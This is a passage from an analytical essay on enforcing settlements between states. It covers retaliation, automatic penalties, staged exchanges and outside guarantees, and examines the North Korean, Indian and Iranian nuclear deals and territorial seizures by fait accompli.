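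The argument implies that good behaviour under easy terms is little evidence of how a former violator would behave under demanding ones, though it does not prove that every breach is deliberate. If a settlement starts with easy obligations and adds hard ones later, the penalties have to grow too.

### Who can act

Parties can arrange enforcement in several ways, each of which gives somebody a different reason to hold back.

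| Means | Who decides that a breach occurred | Why the penalty may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation by the victim | The victim | Punishing is costly or endangers its other aims |
| Automatic penalty | A panel, or a test written in advance | The panel cannot finish its work, or nobody wants to use the penalty |
| Benefits released in stages | Each side, before its next delivery | Too little is left to withhold |
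| Third-party guarantee | The guarantor | It has little at stake, or it favours the violator |

A victim can retaliate without anyone's permission, but it may prefer to overlook the breach. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was ambitious, and cheating was widespread. Downs and colleagues report that a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced, while two American aircraft carriers displaced close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding effectively to the ones they knew about.

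Withholding something the violator wants can work better. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The American government eventually refused to conclude a new strategic weapons treaty until the Soviets corrected the violation. In 1989 the Soviets agreed to dismantle the radar and admitted that it had broken the treaty. By then Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, so the penalty was probably not the only reason. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* studies this case, along with Versailles, Iraq and North Korea, as an answer to Iklé's question.

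Retaliation becomes harder to organize when a treaty has many members. Writing in 2001, Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments little in Iraq's. A country that does not feel threatened has little reason to pay for sanctions. Many American allies also distrusted Washington's evidence. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its partners were using toxic weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that some governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish a violator.

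### Automatic penalties

An automatic penalty takes effect unless the parties agree to stop it. World trade law adopted this approach in 1995. Under the earlier system, a government accused of breaking the rules could block both the panel's report and any retaliation. Downs and colleagues note that members authorized retaliation only once under that system. Under the World Trade Organization, a report takes effect unless every member, including the government that won the case, votes to reject it. The snapback of United Nations sanctions on Iran reverses the veto in the same way.

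Such a rule removes the violator's veto but still depends on people to apply it. The United States blocked new appointments to the organization's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear cases. A government that lost before a panel could then delay the penalty by filing an appeal that the body could not hear. The winning government may also decide not to retaliate, since raising tariffs hurts its own consumers.

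A settlement can leave the enforcer less discretion by defining a violation in advance. The two farms could agree that the water board will close a farm's valve for a week whenever its meter passes a set figure. Nobody then has to argue about motives, but a faulty meter can trigger the same penalty as deliberate overuse, and the test misses water taken through a pipe that bypasses the meter.

### Benefits released in stages

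Instalments can restrain an aggressor, and they can also keep both sides of an exchange from quitting before it is complete. Suppose A and B each hold goods worth 100 points to themselves and 150 to the other, so each would gain 50 from a complete exchange. If A hands over everything first, B ends up 100 points better off by keeping its own goods than by delivering them.

If the parties exchange a little at a time, one that takes a delivery without making its own keeps the value of that step but loses its gain from all later steps. Ignoring discounting, it will continue if no step is more than a third of what remains. Starting with goods worth 100, they could exchange 33, then 22, then 15, and after ten steps less than 2 would be left. Nothing follows the last delivery, so the parties still need another reason to make it, but with so little left, the prospect of future trade or a small deposit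 in escrow might be enough.

Exchanging concessions in small steps works for money, fuel or the lifting of sanctions, but it works badly when one step makes a party defenceless. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) argues that this is why the two sides in a civil war usually cannot disarm gradually without outside help. They can postpone disarmament and match each other's steps, but eventually both must pass the point where they could no longer survive an attack. An enemy who intends to attack can comply with every step until then. Even a 5 percent risk of annihilation may make a plan unacceptable.

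### Guarantees in civil wars

States that make peace usually keep their armies, so each can still defend itself if the other cheats. To settle a civil war, the government and the rebels have to merge their forces. Walter argues that they therefore need an outside power to protect them until a new government and army are in place.

She tested this on 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. To count as successful, a settlement had to come from real bargaining, leave the opposition intact, and end the war for at least five years. All six wars with an outside guarantee ended in successful settlements, compared with only two of the 35 without one. The correlation between a guarantee and a settlement was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.38 for a military stalemate, the next best predictor, and 0.26 for the presence of a mediator.

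Many of the 35 wars never reached serious negotiations, so a guarantee had no chance to help. Among the 17 that did, negotiations succeeded in all six wars with a guarantee and in two of the 11 without one. If guarantees made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 440. The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, support Walter's explanation because neither side in either war had an organized army of its own that could launch a surprise attack.

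Walter argues that a guarantee is credible only if the outside power has its own interest in the settlement, enough force to punish either side, and a way to show that it will act. In Zimbabwe in 1979, the rebels signed only after Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth troops at the rebel fighters' assembly points. That force could not have won a war, but an attack on the assembly points would have drawn Britain in. Walter's conditions can also be used to judge the guarantees proposed for Ukraine.

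A weaker guarantee was enough when the parties kept more power. In Sudan in 1972, the southern rebels had little more than a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie. But the agreement also gave the south a regional government with its own revenue and split the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. The emperor lost his throne in 1974, but the peace lasted until 1983, when Sudan's president broke up the southern region. In Lebanon in 1958, by contrast, the political terms were limited, and the United States stationed about 14,000 troops there.

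Six guarantees are a small sample, and how Walter classified them matters. She counted implicit promises, which are easier to recognize once peace has held. She also concedes that a very large foreign force blurs the line between a negotiated peace and an imposed one. Walter counts Lebanon in 1976 as a success backed by Syrian troops, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. If Lebanon were counted as a failure, guarantees would have succeeded in five of six cases, still a much higher rate than two in 11.

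Rwanda's genocide came after the period she studied, but it shows what can happen when the outsiders have little at stake. About 2,500 United Nations peacekeepers were there to support the 1993 peace agreement. When the genocide began in April 1994, extremists murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its contingent. The Security Council then voted to cut the force to 270.

### Ceasefires between states

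In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna compared how long peace lasted after 48 ceasefires in wars between states since the Second World War. Her statistical model of the risk that fighting would resume accounted for how decisively one side had won, how costly the war had been and how strong the two sides were. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarized zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all appeared to help.

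A guarantor or peacekeeping force can increase the losses an attacker would suffer, while a demilitarized zone makes an attack slower and easier to see. A joint commission gives the two sides a place to raise an incident before either retaliates. This matters especially after an earlier defection, when each side will be quick to mistake an accident for another violation.

In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen found that ceasefires between states were significantly more likely to fail if outsiders had pressed the parties to stop fighting. They argue that when two states stop on their own, the terms usually reflect what both have learned on the battlefield. If an outside power stops them early, one side may still believe it would do better by fighting on, and it can resume the war once the pressure eases.

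Fortna's results are compatible with this. An outside power can force two states to sign without promising to punish whichever breaks the terms, and it may turn to other problems once the shooting stops. If it wants the ceasefire to last, it has to keep up the pressure or help the parties agree on terms they would keep on their own.

### Do guarantors choose the easy cases?

Governments choose which settlements to guarantee. A cautious government may send troops only where peace already looks likely, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are. It may also send them where nothing else has worked, which would have the opposite effect.

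Suppose that 70 percent of settlements in easy cases and 30 percent in hard ones last without a guarantee, and that a guarantee raises both rates by 20 percentage points. If guarantors take all the easy cases and none of the hard ones, 90 percent of guaranteed settlements last, compared with 30 percent of the others, so the guarantee seems to add 60 points. If they take only the hard cases and leave all the easy ones, 50 percent of guaranteed settlements last, compared with 70 percent of the others, so the guarantee seems to do harm.

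Walter's figures do not rule out the first possibility. She included only talks that both sides seemed to take seriously, but a guarantor could still have chosen the most promising of these. The parties may also have asked for a guarantor only after resolving everything else. She could not use a standard regression to separate the effect of guarantees from other influences, because no guaranteed settlement had failed.

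Fortna's later work on civil wars, *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases. After allowing for this, she estimated that they reduce the risk of renewed war by more than half. But she could adjust only for difficulties she could measure, such as how a war had ended and how many people it had killed. A government deciding whether to send troops may also know from private talks that one side intends to cheat.

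## What happened when states kept part of a disputed nuclear programme?

North Korea, India and Iran each agreed to a settlement that let them keep part of a disputed nuclear programme. North Korea's lasted eight years, and Iran's was in full operation for less than two and a half years. India's has held since 2008, but India had to give up much less.

*Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (Bas and Coe, 2018) presents a theory in which governments are most likely to make such a deal when a programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, but not in between.

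### Early deals and late deals

In this theory, a deal is possible only if the two sides would otherwise end up in a damaging conflict, such as sanctions or war. A nuclear weapon shifts bargaining power, so one side gains what the other loses. If the rival would tolerate the weapon, a deal would spare neither side any damage, and the rival would have no punishment to enforce it with.

As a nuclear programme advances, it becomes more valuable to the state building it, so the state will want more in return for giving it up. Suppose a weapon would be worth 100 points to that state. Leaving aside sanctions and war, a programme with a 20 percent chance of success is worth about 20 points, and one with a 60 percent chance is worth about 60.

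The threat behind the deal also has to become harsher as the programme nears success. Sanctions may deter cheating when a weapon is years away, because the state would suffer them for years and might still not get one. A state that could finish a weapon within months can put up with months of sanctions, so only an immediate attack would stop it. Its rival also has more reason to attack at that point, since waiting would probably mean facing a nuclear-armed opponent. Bas and Coe therefore expect a late deal to be more generous than an early one and to rest on the threat of immediate conflict.

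In between, the state wants more than an early deal would give it, but its rival cannot yet credibly threaten war. Suppose the state is five years away from a late deal worth 60 points, has a 75 percent chance of reaching it, and has a yearly discount factor δ of 0.9. Waiting is worth about 27 points, so the state refuses an offer of 20. If its rival raises the offer to 30, the state can take the payments and continue its programme in secret, risking nothing worse than sanctions.

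The prospect of a late deal can also rule out an early one. A state that is ten years away, with an even chance of getting there, values waiting at about 10 points and should accept 20 now. If it is sure a late deal will come, waiting is worth 21 points, so it refuses the 20. Its rival would do better to convince it that no late deal will be offered, but this is hard to do credibly, because a late deal will still be better than war when the time comes.

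Bas and Coe tested these predictions against past deals over nuclear programmes and found support for them. Such a test can't be very strong, because few states have had a programme worth bargaining over, and it is hard to reconstruct how close other governments thought each one was to success.

In an earlier model, which Muhammet Bas and Coe published in Coe's dissertation, one state can see only part of the other's progress. They conclude that some states may invest in a programme as much to get a better deal as to get a weapon. Outcomes in the model depend largely on luck, such as when the programme makes a breakthrough and when the rival finds out. If preventive war were easier, states would be less inclined to start a programme, but the rival would be less willing to make concessions for a deal. The model helps weigh these opposing effects.

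### Why more capability can bring less leverage

*Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) examines how states bargain with nuclear latency, the technical capacity to make a weapon. A state doing this has to convince others that it will build a bomb if they refuse its demands, and that it won't if they agree. Each step towards the bomb makes the threat easier to believe but the promise harder to believe.

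In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) places the "sweet spot" for extracting concessions from Washington at the point when a state first acquires a plant for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which means extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Before then, the state has little to threaten with. As its programme advances further, it must accept tighter limits and closer monitoring before anyone will believe its promise, and the programme becomes harder to reverse.

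His examples include Japan, which played up the prospect of acquiring nuclear weapons in the 1960s while seeking the return of Okinawa from the United States. North Korea was more willing to promise restraint in 1994 than in 2007, after it had tested a weapon. He allows that a state with an advanced programme, such as Iran, could still reassure others if it were willing to make large sacrifices at the outset for modest rewards.

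Bas and Coe expect late deals to be generous, while Volpe expects them to be poor bargains for the state with the programme. They differ partly because Bas and Coe ask how much the rival must offer, while Volpe subtracts what the state must give up to make its promise credible. A state that receives 60 points but gives up 45 keeps 15, which is less than the 16 kept by a state that receives 20 and gives up 4.

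Volpe also measures progress differently from Bas and Coe. He describes North Korea in 1994 as having little latency. Yet it had a working reactor and a reprocessing plant, and the United States was considering an attack, so the deal looks late in Bas and Coe's terms. The 1994 deal can therefore seem to support either theory.

### The three settlements

The table compares the terms of the three agreements and what became of them.

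| | North Korea, 1994 | India, 2005–2008 | Iran, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged breach | Undeclared plutonium production | A 1974 test using a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes | Secret enrichment work and weapons research |
| What the state kept | Used fuel under seal, and any plutonium already extracted | Its weapons and eight uninspected power reactors | Limited enrichment and a small uranium stock |
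| What inspectors could check | The frozen sites, with past production left until later | Civilian sites only | Declared sites, uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and, after a request, other sites |
| Main penalty for a breach | Loss of fuel oil and new reactors | Loss of nuclear trade after a test | Return of sanctions |
| Outcome | Collapse in 2002–2003 | Still in force | US withdrawal in 2018, return of UN sanctions in 2025 |

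### North Korea's sealed fuel

North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium only once, about 90 grams. Samples from Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, indicated that it had extracted plutonium several times. North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, though it suspended its withdrawal that June. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements that would have revealed how much plutonium the reactor had already made. The United States was considering a strike on Yongbyon when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped restart negotiations.

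Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor, its reprocessing plant and work on two larger reactors. The United States agreed to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and to arrange the construction of two power reactors less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003. The 8,000 fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for about five bombs, stayed in North Korea under seal. American intelligence thought North Korea might already have extracted enough plutonium for one or two more.

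The parties postponed dealing with that earlier plutonium. North Korea did not have to let the IAEA check whether its 1992 declaration was complete until much of the work on the new reactors was done, but it had to do so before their key nuclear parts arrived. North Korea's hardest step therefore came in the middle of a staged exchange, and the reactor project never got that far.

Volpe argues that Washington could believe North Korea's promise because the regime briefly depended on energy imports under the agreement to survive. But Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, with help from Pakistan. American officials confronted it that October and said it had admitted to the programme, which North Korea later denied.

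The United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and extracted the plutonium from the rods. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Its enrichment programme was probably still years from producing a bomb, but the penalty for it led North Korea to end the freeze on plutonium that it could use within months.

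Critics see this as rewarding a violation. North Korea received oil while it kept its plutonium and opened a second route to a bomb. Some also think foreign aid helped the government survive the famine of the 1990s. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) concludes from four cases, including North Korea, that the international system rewards states that seek nuclear weapons and endangers those that comply.

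Defenders of the agreement answer that North Korea extracted no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. American officials had estimated that the two larger reactors, once complete, could produce enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year. Those reactors deteriorated during the freeze, and North Korea never finished them, even after the agreement ended. The seals on the fuel rods gave much less protection, because North Korea could break them in a day. Sending the rods abroad at the start would have made the settlement safer, though North Korea would probably have demanded more in return.

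Nobody knows what would have happened without the agreement. The alternative in 1994 might have been a war that killed very large numbers of people in South Korea, or sanctions that North Korea ignored while it finished the reactors. If so, the eight-year delay was worth the large amount of oil supplied in return. The case against the agreement is stronger if the North Korean government would otherwise have collapsed or given up more, but there's little direct evidence for either.

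### India's uninspected reactors

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its weapons did not violate it, but India was accused of misusing a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor, which used heavy water from the United States. India called the explosion peaceful. In response, the main exporting countries tightened their rules, and from 1992 they generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a country that did not accept inspections of all its nuclear sites. India tested again in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power.

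In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to seek an exception to nuclear export rules for India. India separated its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under IAEA inspection by 2014. The other eight remained outside inspection, as did its fast breeder reactors, which can produce large amounts of plutonium. The exporting countries granted the exception in September 2008, and the American agreement with India took effect a few months after the IAEA approved the inspection terms.

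India also repeated its voluntary promise not to test. American law provides for ending nuclear cooperation if it tests, but India faces no such penalty for making more warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025.

Imported fuel can help a military programme even if inspectors account for every kilogram of it. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors need 270, leaving 30 for weapons. If it imports 200 tonnes for the reactors, it can put 230 tonnes of its own uranium to military use. This was a real concern with India, which was so short of uranium in 2008 that its power reactors ran at around half their capacity. The growth of India's arsenal doesn't prove that imports caused it, since India could have expanded the arsenal without them by giving weapons priority over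 electricity.

Supporters argue that India was not going to disarm, so the choice was between inspecting some of its reactors and inspecting very few. They also valued closer relations with India as China grew stronger. In their view, the United States gave up a ban that had failed to stop India from building nuclear weapons, and gained more inspections and a partner in return.

India has kept to the terms, but they required little that it didn't already want to do. As with the shallow treaties Downs and colleagues describe, its compliance is weak evidence that it would keep a deal limiting its arsenal.

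Other states could also learn from India's reward. Pakistan asked for the same exception, and when the United States refused, China agreed to supply Pakistan with two more reactors. The United States could reply that India, unlike a treaty member that cheats, had never promised to forgo weapons. That distinction limits the precedent, but it also means that India was treated better for refusing to join the treaty than it could have expected if it had joined and cheated.

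### Iran's limits in 2015

Iran was a treaty member. According to Volpe, it had begun building centrifuge enrichment plants at Natanz by the late 1990s, and outsiders exposed them in August 2002. The IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005 and later concluded that it had run a coordinated effort to develop a weapon until the end of 2003. The Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006.

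In 2005 Iran offered to begin with about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but European governments wanted it to give up enrichment altogether. It had about 19,000 by July 2015, when it reached an agreement with six powers and the European Union that allowed it to keep enriching with 5,060. Bas and Coe would expect this, since the deal was more generous to Iran than the terms on offer ten years earlier, and Israel and the United States had both threatened force. But Iran also made major concessions before getting the main sanctions relief in January 2016, as Volpe would expect. It sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete.

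| | Before the agreement | Under the agreement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Highest enrichment | 20 percent, until an interim deal in 2013 | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium gas | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuge workshops | No regular monitoring | Continuous monitoring | 20 years |
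| Uranium mines and mills | No regular monitoring | Continuous monitoring | 25 years |

The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contained about 203 kilograms of uranium. Enriched to 3.67 percent, that uranium included 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold for a weapon. American officials estimated that Iran would now need a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

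Inspectors could also ask to see sites Iran had not declared. If Iran objected, the two sides had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide, by a vote of at least five, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics thought 24 days was long enough to remove small items, though Iran would have found it hard to remove all traces of work with uranium.

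If one party accused another of a serious breach, the parties had up to 35 days to resolve it among themselves. After that, the accuser could notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions suspended. If it did not, the sanctions returned, a mechanism known as snapback. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution, so Russia could not protect Iran by itself. Even a dispute over access followed by the full procedure would take 89 days, well within the year Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb.

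Snapback was a blunt penalty, because Iran had warned that it would stop observing the limits if sanctions returned. It was also one-sided, since Iran's only comparable way to punish a party that stopped providing the benefits was to break the limits itself.

### The American withdrawal

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. These were objections to the terms, not claims that Iran had breached them. The United States broke this settlement, although Iran was the party that had defected before 2015.

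American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so European governments could not preserve the benefits without the United States. Iran kept to the limits for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on both its stock of enriched uranium and its level of enrichment. In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, but 13 of the other 14 members of the Security Council objected, mostly because the United States had already left the agreement. Iran ended the inspectors' extra rights of access in February 2021, and by April it was enriching to 60 percent.

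A party that thinks the other side might withdraw can break a settlement it would otherwise have kept, before any withdrawal happens. In the earlier game, a defector that kept an asset raising its payoff from another defection to 7 needed a δ of at least 2/3 to cooperate. If its δ is 0.9 but it expects a one-in-four chance each year that the other side will withdraw whatever the defector does, its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, which is just enough. If the chance is three in ten, its effective δ is 0.63, and it does better to cheat.

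Bell and colleagues (2023) credit domestic consensus in the United States with making its nonproliferation deals credible over the long term. The Iran agreement lacked that consensus. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) recommended consulting Congress more closely, possibly giving it a chance to reject a deal by joint resolution, and doing more to make sanctions relief prompt. Congress had reviewed the Iran agreement in 2015, when opponents failed to block it, and they still opposed it when their party won the presidency.

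### The attacks and snapback in 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. The same day, as Fakti.bg's *IAEA warns about Iran* recounts, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day. They never went, because Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned visit. The United States later joined the campaign and struck three nuclear sites. Iran then stopped inspectors from visiting the bombed sites.

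Britain, France and Germany started snapback on 28 August. They offered to delay it for up to six months if Iran restored access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but decided that Iran had not done enough. A resolution to keep the sanctions suspended won only four of the 15 votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September, three weeks before the right to restore them would have expired.

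The snapback procedure worked as intended, in that Russia and China could not stop it. But both refused to recognize the result, and Iran argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by failing to provide the promised benefits. By then Iran had been beyond the limits for six years, so a penalty meant to deter a breach came too late to prevent it.

### The position in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. The two sides signed a memorandum in June to end the war. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire. By November the US Navy was blockading Iran.

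The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stockpile, from June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent (Outlook India, *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*). At 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten weapons after further enrichment. In June 2026 the agency could not say how much Iran still had or where it was (Liechtenstein 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*). In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

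In its report of 13 November, the IAEA expressed growing concern about the Isfahan plant. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that the agency had observed regular traffic at the entrance to nearby tunnels, where it believes Iran is storing highly enriched uranium. The IAEA has proposed restoring access in small steps. Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. Iran has the same reason Iraq once had to fear that inspections would help an attacker, though hiding the uranium also preserves its option to build a weapon.

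Each side wants the other to commit first. The United States demands written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its stock and never resume enrichment. Araghchi asks what use an agreement would be if the other side might break it within two months. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala reported on 30 November that Iran had set seven conditions for talks, including an end to the blockade and sanctions relief. In early December Lebanon24, citing Axios, quoted an American official as saying that the two governments were not negotiating. JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) relays a report that the United States and Israel were considering another offensive.

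### Two readings of the Iran agreement

Supporters of the 2015 agreement can argue that it limited Iran's programme for a useful period, and that the United States gave up the rest of that period. In June 2025, after the agreement had broken down, Iran's stock contained about 35 times as much uranium-235 as the agreement had allowed, and in a much more dangerous form. The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the American strikes had delayed the programme by one to two years, whereas the agreement's main limits on uranium would have lasted until 2031, with inspectors present.

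Opponents answer that Iran recovered so quickly because of what it had kept. It had stored its surplus centrifuges, and its engineers had kept working with the remaining machines. Iran had also preserved detailed records of its earlier weapons research, in an archive that Israeli agents removed from Tehran in 2018. Even if everyone had complied, the limit on centrifuges would have begun to ease around the start of 2026. Iran could then have become stronger without breaking any promise, which is the shift in power that makes a weakening side consider war.

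The value of the delay depends on whether the parties would have used it to negotiate longer limits or Iran would have waited for the existing ones to expire. The agreement did not last long enough to show which would have happened. In the early years, Iran observed strict limits while it was receiving benefits, but the benefits never became reliable enough to test whether it would accept new limits.

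Other governments have also seen how the three states fared, and HCSS thinks the pattern encourages proliferation. *The Wrong Model* describes how North Korea cites the fall of Libya's government, which had given up its programme, as a reason to keep its own weapons. North Korea has tested six weapons without an attack on its nuclear sites, whereas Iran stopped short of a weapon and has been at war twice. Mehta and Whitlark describe the wider dispute over whether the capacity to build a bomb deters attackers or provokes sanctions and preventive strikes. Iran's experience may discourage a government from starting a programme, but a government already close to a bomb could conclude that stopping there is more dangerous than finishing.

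## What happens when a state keeps land it took by force?

A state that takes land by force can keep it if the victim would lose more by fighting for it than by letting it go. The fighting may then stop without any agreement on who owns the land, which leaves other governments to decide whether to treat the occupier as its owner.

### The fait accompli

In a fait accompli, a state takes something limited, such as a piece of land, and leaves its opponent to choose between accepting the loss and going to war. A victim that does nothing has lost the land, which it would still hold if the state had only threatened to take it.

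Suppose a strip of land is worth 10 points to each side, each would lose 25 points in a war, not counting the land, and each would have an even chance of ending up with the strip. The victim loses 10 points by accepting the seizure and an average of 30 by fighting, so it accepts. The aggressor gains 10 if the victim accepts and loses an average of 20 if the victim fights, so the seizure is worth attempting if the chance of war is below one in three. But if the victim thinks that accepting will bring three more seizures of the same size, and that fighting would prevent them, it expects to lose 40 points by accepting, so it fights.

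For an article published in 2017, the political scientist Dan Altman compiled a list of land grabs since 1918, including those the victim accepted without a war. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), he found that states took territory by fait accompli 112 times between 1918 and 2016. Over the same period, he found only 13 cases in which a public threat led a state to hand over territory. The publisher's description of his 2026 book *Taking Territory*, which the bookseller Sanctum Books reproduces, gives a broader count of 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024.

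Seizures have also become smaller. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) found that attempts to conquer whole states declined after the Second World War, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, aggressors often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the victim is less likely to fight, though they still risk war.

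Five well-known cases show how differently that gamble can turn out.

| Seizure | Victim's response | Who held the land afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Western Paracel Islands, by China, 1974 | South Vietnam lost a short naval battle | China |
| Falkland Islands, by Argentina, 1982 | Britain fought a ten-week war | Britain |
| Greater Hanish, by Eritrea, 1995 | Yemen fought for three days, then accepted arbitration | Yemen, from 1998 |
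| Heights near Kargil, by Pakistan, 1999 | India fought a war limited to the area | India |
| Crimea, by Russia, 2014 | Ukraine withdrew its troops | Russia |

Many scholars credit the decline of conquest to a norm of territorial integrity, the shared rule that states must not take each other's land. Altman disagrees because seizures of small, unguarded places have not declined. He concludes that states are still willing to change borders but avoid aggression that is likely to cause a war. The two explanations are hard to separate because part of the risk of war comes from outsiders who defend the rule, as when a large coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait after Iraq annexed it in 1990.

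A seizure may also bring benefits that have little to do with the land. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) argues that the material or ethnic value of disputed land explains few of the seizures since 1945. It also argues that those responsible often want to be seen taking the land, and that many attempts begin with officers who hope to advance their careers. If so, making land less profitable to hold may do little to protect it.

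In slides published by NSI (2018), an American research company, Altman suggested that the best protection is often a tripwire, a small force that an aggressor would have to fight to take the land. Although Western troops could not have held West Berlin, the Soviet Union would have had to attack them to take it. Commonwealth troops served the same purpose in Zimbabwe. Altman warned that a tripwire of allied troops may not be enough and that using American troops may not be worth the risk. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast are more sceptical of tripwires in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), arguing that an aggressor can quickly overrun a small force and present the government that sent it with a fait accompli.

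### Peace without title

Other governments can refuse to recognize a seizure even if they won't fight to reverse it. Japan began its conquest of Manchuria in September 1931. On 7 January 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognize any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by violating the 1928 pact renouncing war. This policy became known as the Stimson doctrine, and the League of Nations adopted a similar position in March.

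When other governments refuse to recognize a conquest, the state that made it controls the land but does not hold title, the legal right to own and govern it. The two armies can agree to stop at a line while the victim and other governments still regard the land beyond it as occupied. In October 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted 143 to five to declare Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions invalid. A ceasefire on the front line would leave Russia in control of the land it holds there but would not change the Assembly's position.

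An occupier without legal title has trouble doing business with other countries. Turkish troops have held northern Cyprus since 1974, and only Turkey recognizes the state there. In 1994 the European Union's highest court ruled that member states could not accept export certificates from the northern authorities. Two years later the European Court of Human Rights held that Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, still owned her land in the north, and Turkey eventually paid her more than a million euros for denying her access to it. After Russia annexed Crimea, the European Union banned imports from the peninsula and most investment in it.

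Non-recognition also preserves the victim's claim. The United States never recognized the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and diplomats from the three countries kept working in Washington for half a century. When Soviet power collapsed in 1991, the countries could present their independence as the restoration of existing states.

Even if other states refuse to recognize the seizure, the occupier still has the land and can tax and conscript its people, mine its minerals and build bases on it. Non-recognition therefore reduces the reward for a seizure but not the land's military value. It did not stop Japan from invading the rest of China in 1937, or Russia from attacking Ukraine again in 2022.

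Despite these failures, non-recognition may have deterred some seizures, since nobody can count the ones that leaders considered and abandoned. But most of the evidence for the territorial norm's effect on conquest did not hold up when Altman tested it with his new data. In *Denying the Spoils of War* (2018), Joseph O'Mahoney argues that non-recognition serves a different purpose, because a public refusal shows each government that the others still accept the rule, even if it doesn't dislodge the occupier.

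Nearly all governments still accept the norm against conquest, at least in words. Aeon's *How it became wrong for nations to conquer others* notes that hardly anyone openly defends annexation by conquest. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be more tempted to wage wars of conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly if other states recognize the transfer.

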